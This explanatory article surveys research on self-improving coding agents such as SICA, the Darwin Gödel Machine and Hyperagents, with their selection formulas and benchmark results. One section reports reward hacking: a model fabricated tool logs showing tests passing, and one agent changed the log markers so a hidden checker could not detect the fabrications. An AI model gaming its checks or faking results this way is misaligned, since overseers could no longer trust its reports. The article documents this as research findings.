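The much larger gains in the last column came mainly from the agent's decision to send questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o, which was the easiest way it had found to improve its scaffold.

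The agent rewrote itself differently for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its prompts, it deleted the call to the language model and wrote an ordinary search through the possible expressions. The search solved every puzzle, because there are few enough combinations for a program to try them all. In other runs, the agent kept the model and added code to check its answers, which raised accuracy by more than ten points. When Yin and colleagues started the agent from weak prompts, it never outperformed Tree of Thoughts.

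The agent also damaged itself fairly often. Over 100 attempts on the maths problems, performance dropped temporarily in 92 and finished below the starting level in 14. Another four attempts ended unexpectedly, usually because the agent had broken its own self-improvement code. Unlike the success-story algorithm, Gödel Agent has no fixed rule that restores saved values after a bad change. It has only advice in its prompt to restore an earlier state if a bug persists, so its recovery depends on the model's judgement.

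A score also doesn't reveal which parts of a rewrite are useful. The best solver for general-knowledge questions included a worked example with the placeholder text "Lorem Ipsum?" as its question and A as its answer. The example stayed because the solver as a whole scored well.

Gödel Agent's goal is set by an English instruction in its prompt to keep improving its ability to solve tasks "accurately and efficiently", and by a scoring function, written by the researchers, that measures its success on the validation questions. The prompt gives the agent unrestricted access to change its logic and manipulate its environment, with no exception for the scoring function. The agent could therefore have misled itself about its progress by altering the function, but it could not have raised the reported results this way, because the researchers ran the final tests on separate questions.

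### SICA, a coding agent that edits its whole codebase

STOP and Gödel Agent worked on puzzles and exam questions. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, April 2025) applied self-rewriting to an agent that does practical programming. The agent, called SICA, can edit all of its own Python code, and the same agent does the programming tasks and makes the changes.

The first version of SICA could open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands and pass work to sub-agents for coding, problem-solving and reasoning. A second language model, the overseer, checked on progress every 30 seconds and could stop an agent that was stuck. The overseer was part of the code that SICA could rewrite.

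Each round starts by testing the newest version on a set of benchmarks and saving the results in an archive. The version with the highest utility so far then analyzes the archive, chooses one improvement and writes the next version. In one recorded round, a sub-agent compared earlier versions and looked at the tasks on which they did best and worst. A second sub-agent wrote a tool for summarizing edits, along with tests, and a third checked that the tool worked. The round took about ten minutes.

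A bad version stays in the archive, but SICA does not build on it unless it has the highest utility. The utility function combines the benchmark score, the cost in dollars and the time in seconds:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300))

An agent that times out after 300 seconds gets half of this value. Suppose an agent scores 0.6, costs $2 and takes 120 seconds per problem. Its utility is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65. A second agent scores 0.7 but costs $5 and takes 240 seconds, so its utility is 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.525. SICA would build on the first agent, although the second solves more problems.

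Under these weights, an agent that gave up immediately would score 0 on the tasks but earn full marks for cost and time, giving it a utility of 0.5. An agent that solved 40% of the problems at $6 and 240 seconds each would get only 0.35. No version in the published run gave up like this, but a longer search might have produced one that did.

### SICA's gains in early 2025

Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds for about $7,000, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmarks included 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from LiveCodeBench (which resembles competitive programming), and two sets of their own tasks, for editing files and for finding where code defines a name.

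| Version | SWE-bench Verified subset | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Finding definitions | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | 82% | 35% | $1.91 | 130 s |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | 88% | 31% | $2.70 | 148 s |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | 88% | 40% | $2.03 | 126 s |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | 86% | 40% | $1.66 | 113 s |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | 94% | 34% | $2.20 | 117 s |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | 91% | 40% | $1.70 | 115 s |

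The most useful edits were tools that experienced programmers would recognize:

- An editor that changes selected lines, where the first version had to overwrite the whole file.
- A tool that finds definitions by parsing the structure of Python code, which SICA added in version 9.
- A faster version of that tool, which first narrows the search with a plain text search.
- Shorter reports of each edit, which leave the model less text to process.

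The rise from 17% to 53% is too large to be chance, but score changes from one version to the next are unreliable. With 50 tasks, luck can easily move a score by seven points. Version 4 gained 16 points over version 3 after an edit that only simplified some tests, and version 13 fell to 27% before version 14 reached the peak. Since 53% was the best of 16 scores, the final 51% is probably a fairer estimate.

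Much of the early gain also came from speed. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit held the first version below what its model could do, so faster editing let the agent finish more tasks. The reported score came from the same tasks used to choose between versions. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) ran a different search over scaffold edits and tested the results on Polyglot tasks not used for selection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 57.4% to 65.2% and GPT-4o from 22.0% to 28.4%. The starting scaffolds and tasks were different, but these gains of six to eight points suggest that SICA's 36-point gain depended heavily on its slow start.

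SICA's absolute scores are now well out of date. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists later systems that reached between 71% and 78% on SWE-bench Verified. One of them, MemCoder, scored 68.4% before any improvement, so the improvement accounts for only about nine points of its final score.

### When the model was already strong

Robeyns and colleagues also tested SICA on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the hardest science questions in GPQA. OpenAI's o3-mini, which served as the reasoning sub-agent, scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA when used alone. The complete agent averaged only 76% across the two, and about eight rounds of rewriting brought little improvement.

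In many runs, the main agent just passed the problem to o3-mini, so new tools could not help. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some additions, such as extra steps for checking the reasoning, interrupted a model that OpenAI had already trained to reason at length. They also struggled to get original ideas from the agent. A poor early idea often led to several variations on it, each requiring another expensive test.

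Robeyns and colleagues wrote SICA's utility formula, which the loop uses to choose which version of the agent to build on. The agent does not calculate utility when it picks a command or edits a file; it gets each action from the language model. Robeyns and colleagues do not specify whether the agent could have changed the scoring code, although the codebase it was free to edit included the two home-made benchmarks, which it had written under human direction.

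## The Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps rewrites that score well

SICA always builds on the version with the highest utility so far, so it abandons changes that lower the score at first but would have led to better versions later. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, a month after SICA, stores every version that still works and can start the next rewrite from any of them. It is modeled on biological evolution, where mutations aren't checked in advance and selection acts on the results.

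### One iteration, step by step

The archive starts with a single agent, a frozen language model with only a shell tool and a deliberately crude editing tool. The editing tool displays files only in full, and to change one line the model has to write out the entire file again.

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent, the agent that will rewrite itself. An outer program draws the parent at random, with odds that favor agents with high scores and few children. For each agent i, the program uses its score α_i, the share of tasks it solved, and n_i, the number of its children that can still edit code:

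s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α_i − 0.5)))

w_i = s_i / (1 + n_i)

p_i = w_i / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N)

The value s_i is 0.5 for an agent that solves half its tasks, and it falls steeply for lower scores. Dividing by 1 + n_i lowers the weight of agents that already have working children. The last line turns the weights into probabilities. Here is how the formula works for three invented agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | s | Weight | Probability |
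|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but B is more likely to become the next parent because nobody has tried to improve it yet. Even C has a chance of about one in nine. Only an agent with a perfect score is excluded from selection.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, follows a fixed prompt to analyze the parent's test logs and decide what to change. Zhang and colleagues show this in their appendix, though elsewhere they describe the parent as analyzing its own logs. o1 receives the agent's code, the log of a task that the agent failed, the attempted fix, and the hidden tests with their results. It must propose one improvement that would help with any project and write it as a problem report like those in SWE-bench. The prompt also includes the researchers' advice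 on building agents, such as avoiding endless loops and not forcing the model to use a particular tool.

The parent then handles this report like any other programming task, except that it edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

The outer program tests the child on 10 tasks to see whether it can still edit code, and if it can, on 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140. On Polyglot, a child must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to get the next 50, and testing ends there. Testing in stages saves money, since 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

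Finally, the outer program adds the child to the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. This acceptance test is much weaker than the Gödel machine's, or even the success-story algorithm's, because a child that scores worse than its parent can pass. The score later affects how often the child becomes a parent.

### Results after 80 iterations

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each benchmark, creating one new agent per iteration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting for both benchmarks. It also attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks.

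| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (50 tasks used in the search) | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot (all tasks) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. OpenHands, a human-designed agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. It was then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. The DGM roughly matched it, but started from a deliberately simple agent, so much of the 30-point rise was catching up with existing human designs. On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent far outscored Aider, a coding agent whose developers had been testing it on that benchmark for over a year.

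Like SICA's peak of 53%, these are the best of many noisy scores, so they are probably somewhat too high. On Polyglot, the best agent's score dropped from 38.0% to 30.7% when it was tested on the full benchmark, while the starting agent's score hardly changed. The best SWE-bench agent was not tested on a wider set of tasks. Its 200 tasks came from only three Python projects, with 153 from Django and the rest from Sphinx and Astropy.

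Three separate runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the improvement there did not depend on one lucky run. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs on SWE-bench. The 50.0% score there is long out of date in absolute terms. Darzi and colleagues cite a 2026 system that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a newer model.

### The winning agent's six edits

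Six successive edits separate the best SWE-bench agent from the starting agent:

1. The agent checks its own answer. If the fix is empty or changes only test files, it starts again, with up to three attempts in all.
2. The viewing tool can show a range of lines instead of the whole file.
3. The editing tool replaces an exact piece of text, provided that the text occurs only once in the file.
4. When the conversation gets too long for the model, the agent summarizes the older part and continues.
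5. The agent produces up to three fixes and runs the project's existing tests on each. A second model call then chooses the best one.
6. Each new attempt can draw on the earlier fixes and their test results, and the agent calls the model to choose only if the best test scores are tied.

The fifth edit partly connected existing code. Zhang and colleagues had already written functions for running the tests and for breaking ties between fixes, but the agent had not been using them to compare several attempts. The best Polyglot agent developed similarly. It makes up to three attempts, runs tests after each one and adds a summary of the failures to the next prompt.

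How an agent implements an idea can matter as much as the idea. Agent 24 introduced the exact text replacement in the third edit and scored 40.5%, and many later agents descend from it. Agent 6 had also received finer editing, but it kept the old command and added options for changing single lines or words. It scored only 23.3%. Its code rejected an edit if the first or last three lines of the file changed too much, which could block ordinary edits such as adding a function at the end. Nobody tested whether this caused the low score.

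In the winning line of descent, the agents from iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. SICA's rule would have left the agent from iteration 56 without successors, since at least one other agent had a higher score. The DGM added it to the archive, where having no children raised its chance of being chosen as a parent. Suppose that its parent had scored 45% and had five working children, while the new agent scored 42%. The parent's weight would be 0.06 and the new agent's would be 0.31, so the new agent would be about five times as likely to become the next parent. In the actual run, further rewrites in this line led to an agent that scored higher than all its predecessors.

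### Runs without self-improvement or without the archive

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version with a fixed improver, the starting agent writes every change, whichever parent is being modified. This is essentially the method of Automated Design of Agentic Systems. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the gain did not require the improver to get better, and the remaining 11 points are the evidence that self-rewriting helped.

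Much of that difference could come from how the agents edited files. The fixed improver had to rewrite a whole file to change any of it, while later agents in the full system could replace a few lines. In the full system, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% under the fixed improver, or about 41 usable agents against 26 over 80 iterations. The full run also cost more than twice as much as the fixed-improver run, which cost about $10,000. Spending as much on the fixed improver might have closed part of the gap, although its gains had tapered off early.

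Without an archive, the outer program keeps only the latest working agent, so every later version inherits a poor edit. The system gained 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot under this setup. Always choosing the best agent as the parent, as SICA does, protects against such edits because the system can return to an earlier agent. With this rule, the SWE-bench score rose to 39.7%. The full system scored ten points higher, and the reason seems to be that it sometimes chooses weaker agents as parents. On Polyglot, a ten-point difference is only five tasks, and the runs also differ by chance.

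### Tests with other models and other tasks

An agent's edits might suit only the model and tasks it evolved with, so Zhang and colleagues tested the two winning scaffolds with a different model or on a different benchmark.

| Scaffold from | Test | Starting scaffold | Winning scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
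| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench did well in every test. On Polyglot, it came within two points of the scaffold evolved on that benchmark, even though its own evolution had used no Polyglot tasks. This is good evidence that its edits help with more than the 200 SWE-bench problems it evolved on.

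The jump from 19.0% to 59.5% is less impressive than it looks, because Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% in a different scaffold in Brand and Denain's comparison. That is more than 40 points above the starting agent, and the two sets of tasks hardly differ enough to explain the gap. The crude starting scaffold must have greatly lowered the model's score, and the winning scaffold mostly fixed that problem.

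The Polyglot scaffold transferred poorly to the two Claude models, solving only about three more of the 225 tasks with each than the starting scaffold did. Gains this small hardly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that its improvements generalize across models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold also scored slightly higher than o3-mini in the winning one, so replacing the model would have helped more than 80 iterations of rewriting.

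The Polyglot edits carried over between programming languages. In another run, the DGM used only Python tasks in its search, and the resulting agent did about as well in the other languages as the agent from the main run.

### Whether a better coder is a better self-improver

The higher share of working children in the full system supports the DGM's assumption that a better coder is also better at rewriting itself.

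But improving an agent also requires working out what is wrong with it, which the assumption doesn't cover. In the DGM, o1 does this every time, with the same prompt. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this fixed step a bottleneck. They also expect the assumption to fail outside programming, where skill at the task may have little to do with skill at editing code.

The Polyglot results are also hard to explain if the benchmark score measures the ability to self-improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting in that run, yet the winning scaffold raised Claude's own Polyglot score by only 1.3 points. By that measure Claude became barely better at rewriting, so a fixed improver should have done almost as well as the full system, but it finished ten points behind. Either the new scaffolds helped with rewriting in ways the benchmark does not measure, and the score is a poor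 guide to what the DGM needs, or part of the gap was luck, and the evidence for self-improvement on Polyglot is weaker than it seems.

A more direct test is to compare agents' scores with how well their descendants do. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation. The assumption seems right for basic skills, since an agent that cannot edit a file reliably will be bad at both jobs. Among agents that have those skills, a higher score is a poor guide to which will have better descendants.

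### What the agents could not edit

The agents could not edit o1's prompt, the benchmark, the model's weights, or the outer program that chooses parents and manages the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive procedure fixed because their computing budget was limited. They also ran all the agents in sandboxes with time limits, and released their code with a warning that model-written programs may behave destructively even without malicious intent.

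The benchmark, which the outer program applies, defines the DGM's goal. No part of the DGM is an explicit utility maximizer, because the agents do not choose actions by calculating expected utilities and the outer program draws parents at random rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. The scores still guide the whole search.

The agents can't rewrite the benchmark because it is kept outside them, but they can still exploit it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that fixed criteria leave such systems open to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In the DGM, o1 saw the hidden tests and could have passed on answers for the agent to store in its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this. The SWE-bench scaffold also did well on Polyglot, which suggests that its gains did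 not come from stored answers.

### The agent that removed the markers

Reward hacking occurred in a side experiment. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case, it produced a log showing six tests passing, though none had run. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, explains in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the log became part of the model's later input, so the agent went on as if its changes had passed the tests.

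Zhang and colleagues had the DGM try to fix this fault. The agents' code added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. A separate checker searched the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool. Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks and received a score from 0 to 2, with up to 1 point for avoiding made-up results and up to 1 for using tools in every model call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checker's code from them.

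In a run of 150 iterations, Agent 96 scored 1.67 with a partial but genuine solution. It came from a line of agents that had improved the tool logs and tried measures such as deleting made-up results from the model's text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. One of them replaced the markers that the checker looked for with a different log format, so the checker found nothing even though the model could still make up results.

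As with Eurisko's H59, the score depended on a record that the program under test could change. The agent could not access the checker, but its own code wrote the log that the checker relied on. Hiding the checker made this kind of cheating less frequent. Judged by score alone, agent 114 would have been the best agent in the run. The researchers discovered what it had done because the archive preserves every code change.

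## Later systems that test whether the improver improves

An agent that is better at tasks may not be better at improving agents, although Zhang and colleagues assumed it would be when they built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). Comparing two agents' final scores after they rewrite themselves would not separate the two skills. Suppose an old agent climbs from 40% to 50% in a day, while its successor climbs from 60% to 65%. The successor's final score is higher because it started higher. Its smaller gain doesn't prove that it is worse at improving agents either, because the tasks left to solve are usually the hardest.

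A fair test gives the old and new improvers the same agent to work on, the same language model and the same budget, and keeps both improvers unchanged during the test. If the old improver raises the agent's score from 40% to 50% and the new one raises it from 40% to 55%, in enough runs to rule out luck, the improver has improved. The tasks should be new to both, because otherwise the new improver might reuse solutions it had already found.

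### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps the DGM's growing tree of agents but picks parents differently. Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade, a concept that Wang and colleagues take from Julian Huxley. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends:

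CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], where a′ ranges over a and all its eventual descendants

U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and E averages over the ways the search might go. An agent with a mediocre score has a high CMP if its descendants are likely to include a very good agent.

Nobody knows this number in the middle of a search, so the machine estimates it by pooling the test results of the clade so far:

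estimate(a) = (tasks passed by a and its descendants) / (tasks attempted by a and its descendants)

In this invented example, A and B are both children of the starting agent, and C is a child of A.

| Agent | Own tests passed | Own score | Clade's tests passed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 60% | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| B | 10 of 20 | 50% | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| C | 6 of 20 | 30% | 6 of 20 | 30% |

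A has the best score, but its only child did badly, so B is the better choice of parent. For each agent, the machine draws a random number from a distribution centred near the agent's estimate, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider if the agent's clade has had few tests. B would be picked most often, but A and C would still have some chance. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

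The estimate is an average, whereas CMP is defined by a maximum. To pull the average towards the best members of each clade, the machine gives more tests to agents that are doing well. It tests one agent on one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that fails its first nine tasks instead of running fifty more. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents.

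Wang and colleagues prove that a search that knew every agent's true CMP could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs take no resources and that every rewrite takes the same amount. These assumptions remove most of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard, which was that the machine has a single lifetime and uses part of it to search for proofs. The real machine also can only estimate CMP. The theorem gives a reason to estimate CMP, but it guarantees nothing about the search that uses the estimate.

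Wang and colleagues checked the estimate against the best score that each agent's descendants reached. They left the agent's own tests and the branch with the best descendant out of the estimate, so that it didn't already include the result it was meant to predict. The correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Agents' own scores, which guide SICA and the DGM, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. If every agent counts equally, the new estimate's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, not far above the 0.41 and 0.44 of the older methods. Each method's figure also comes from its own search tree, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

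Wang and colleagues started each method from the same agent and gave it 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 rewrote the agents and the cheaper GPT-5 mini did the tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
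| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the DGM is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. The reduction in computing time is much larger, but part of it comes from better scheduling. Each processor starts a new job as soon as it finishes the last one, whereas the DGM waits. All these experiments cost about $5,000 in total.

A longer run of 8,000 tests used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of 207 tasks that the search had not used, from a related benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. With the same model, the starting agent solved 34.8% and SWE-agent, a leading human design, solved 39.6%. This is good evidence that the search produced a useful scaffold that matches a human-designed one.

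It is weaker evidence about skill at improving agents. A child inherits nearly all its parent's code, so a good coder tends to have good coders as descendants even if it is a poor improver. CMP combines this inherited skill with skill at rewriting. None of these comparisons gives an early and a late improver the same agent to work on. Some rewrites did change the improvement process, including one in which the agent added a loop that made it revise itself several times for each instruction to do so. Wang and colleagues found this by reading the code, and we can't tell from that whether the loop led to better successors.

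### Comparing failures before an edit

A well-chosen parent can still make a poor edit if it misunderstands why it failed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents but changes the evidence that an agent reads before it rewrites itself. It has three editing procedures, called operators.

| Operator | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | Its log of one failed task |
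| Reaction-norm mutation | Its logs of two different tasks, at least one of them failed |
| Cross-lineage hybridization | Its log of a failed task, and the log of an agent from another line of descent on the same task |

The earlier systems use clonal mutation. The term "reaction norm" comes from biology, where it describes how one set of genes turns out in different environments. In hybridization, an agent works out what another agent did differently and writes its own version instead of splicing in the other's code. If both agents failed, it looks for what each got wrong.

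Comparing logs from different failures might help an agent find the faulty part of its scaffold. Suppose a task depends on five parts and the agent fails because one of them is faulty. With a single log, a random guess among the five is right one time in five. If the same fault also causes a failure on a second task that shares only two of those parts, a guess between those two is right half the time. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified model and confirm it in simulations. Their model assumes that the comparison is sound, but two failures with unrelated causes could lead the agent to the wrong part.

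The comparisons use logs that the search has already collected, so they need no extra tests. The search favours tasks that some earlier agent has failed, so that different lines of descent share more tasks and more comparisons are possible.

Liu and colleagues ran both machines with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model. Each had 200 tests and created 24 new agents. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks the score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with the Huxley machine and to 78.3% with the Mendel machine, a difference of three tasks. The Polyglot results were much further apart:

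| Version | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 77.9% |
| Mendel without hybridization | 74.6% |
| Mendel without reaction-norm mutation | 79.7% |
| Full Mendel-Gödel Machine | 93.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that both new operators, reaction-norm mutation and hybridization, matter and that hybridization matters more. The full system's lead is large, but the reduced versions are hard to rank. Without hybridization, the Mendel machine scored two tasks below the Huxley machine, which has neither operator. Either reaction-norm mutation lowers the score when used alone, or the difference is noise. They acknowledge that cost limited them to few independent runs.

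The Polyglot scaffold also helped on tasks not used in the search. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, the starting scaffold scored 16.7%, the Huxley scaffold 13.3% and the Mendel scaffold 26.7%. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, they scored 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0%, respectively. The Mendel scaffold evolved on SWE-bench also raised the score of a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 45.0% to 75.0% there, while the Huxley scaffold reached 70.0%.

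These results suggest that an improver works better with more informative evidence. But people designed the three operators, and the agents cannot change the rules for when to use each one. The Mendel machine is therefore clearer evidence that people can improve an improver than that an improver can improve itself.

### Scoring edits before running them

Most of the cost of these searches comes from testing new agents, many of which are no better than their parents. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi and colleagues try to predict which edits are worth testing. At each step, a language model proposes eight edits to the scaffold. A simple formula predicts each edit's score from the parent agent's success rate and eight numbers that summarize the edit's text. The search tests only the edit with the highest predicted score.

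On Polyglot, each test of an agent uses 64 tasks. Testing all eight proposals in each of 24 steps would take 12,288 task attempts, while testing one per step takes 1,536. However, fitting the formula to examples first takes another 7,680 attempts, because each run labels 96 edits and tests their parents. The total saving is therefore about a quarter, though it would grow in a longer search because the fitting is done only once. The predictions are also rough, with a rank correlation with measured scores of between 0.18 and 0.34 on edits left out of the fitting.

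To compare methods fairly, Darzi and colleagues reran the Huxley machine's parent selection with the same number of attempts. The rerun tested 144 new agents on Polyglot instead of 24. They ran each method twelve times and scored the final agents on tasks not used in the search. The second benchmark, HumanEval+, tests agents on writing short Python functions.

| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley selection | Predicted scores |
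|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

Predicting scores did at least as well as Huxley selection in every case, but the advantage was small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the advantage was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7, so it may be zero.

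The reruns give better evidence of the size of the gains. Huxley selection gained between 3.7 and 6.6 points, compared with 10 to 17 points in Wang and colleagues' shorter experiments and 27 points on Polyglot in Liu and colleagues' rerun. The models, starting scaffolds and budgets differ, so this is not a failed replication. But the larger gains were measured on the same tasks that guided the search, which tends to inflate them. Luck also affected the results of the twelve runs. Final scores under Huxley selection had standard deviations of 2.4 to 4.7 points, about the size of the Huxley machine's original lead over the DGM.

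The survey by Ren and colleagues also covers agents that create or refine their own tools. Live-SWE-agent does this while working on a task, so it can build a tool for the bug it is fixing. The tool may help a great deal with that bug, but unless the agent keeps it for later tasks, the change is not a lasting rewrite and produces no successor whose skill at making improvements researchers could measure.

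### Hyperagents, with an improver that can rewrite itself

The DGM's agents could not change the prompt used to decide what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction by putting two agents into one editable program. A task agent does the tasks, and a meta agent, the improver, modifies the whole program, including its own code. At the start, the task agent only calls a language model once and returns the answer. The improver receives the code, the earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an instruction that allows it to change anything. In the main experiments, an outer program that the agents cannot edit still chooses the parents and runs the tests.

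On Polyglot, this system did about as well as the DGM. Its score on the 50 tasks used in the search rose from 14% to 34% (the median of five runs), compared with 38% for the DGM. Making the improver editable therefore gave no visible advantage in programming, where people had already written a suitable prompt.

Zhang and colleagues next ran the system for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table shows the median test score of five runs.

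| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM with prompts rewritten by people for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The system almost always produced rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM often produced rewards that only made it stand tall. The system's lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task, but nobody had to adapt the system by hand.

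The improver also changed its own code. In some runs it added a performance tracker that recorded every version's score and calculated whether recent versions were better than older ones. It also built a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths. In later rounds, it read these notes before making changes.

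Zhang and colleagues ran a test close to the ideal one to find out whether such changes made the improver better in general. They moved programs from the paper and robot runs to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The improver could produce new task agents for 50 rounds but could not change itself. They also moved the two halves of the program separately.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 rounds | 95% interval |
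|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The third row is the most direct evidence in this literature that an improver has improved. That run started from the same task agent as the run in the first row, so inherited skill at the task cannot explain its lead. The adapted DGM's agents showed no gain when transferred in the same way.

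The size of the gain may be misleading because every starting score was zero or close to it. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, regardless of how much mathematics the model knew. A large part of the gain may come from noticing and fixing this formatting problem, which is a real but basic skill for an improver. The wide interval for the task agent alone fits this explanation, since a run that fixes the format can score well almost at once.

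A longer experiment also suggests that transferring the improver speeds up early progress more than it raises the final score. After 200 rounds in which the improvers could rewrite themselves, the system that started from scratch reached 0.610 and the one that started with transferred agents reached 0.640, a difference that was not statistically significant. The system could still slightly improve a strong human design, raising the accuracy of ProofAutoGrader, a published grading agent, from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark.

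### AIDE², eight days of rewriting a research agent

Hyperagents began with improvers that could barely do the job, while the company Weco started from a much stronger one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Weco's system, AIDE², in which an outer research agent edits the code of an inner one. The inner agent tries to improve programs, for example by training a more accurate model or finding a better method for a scheduling problem. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, with a scaffold that people at Weco had developed over two years. The inner agent ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

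Each task has a public score, which the inner agent sees while it works, and a private score on data that it never sees. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent's average private score is higher than that of the best version so far. All versions have the same budget, so a version cannot score higher by using a larger one. The private scores are hidden from the inner agent, but the outer agent reads those of earlier versions before it proposes the next one.

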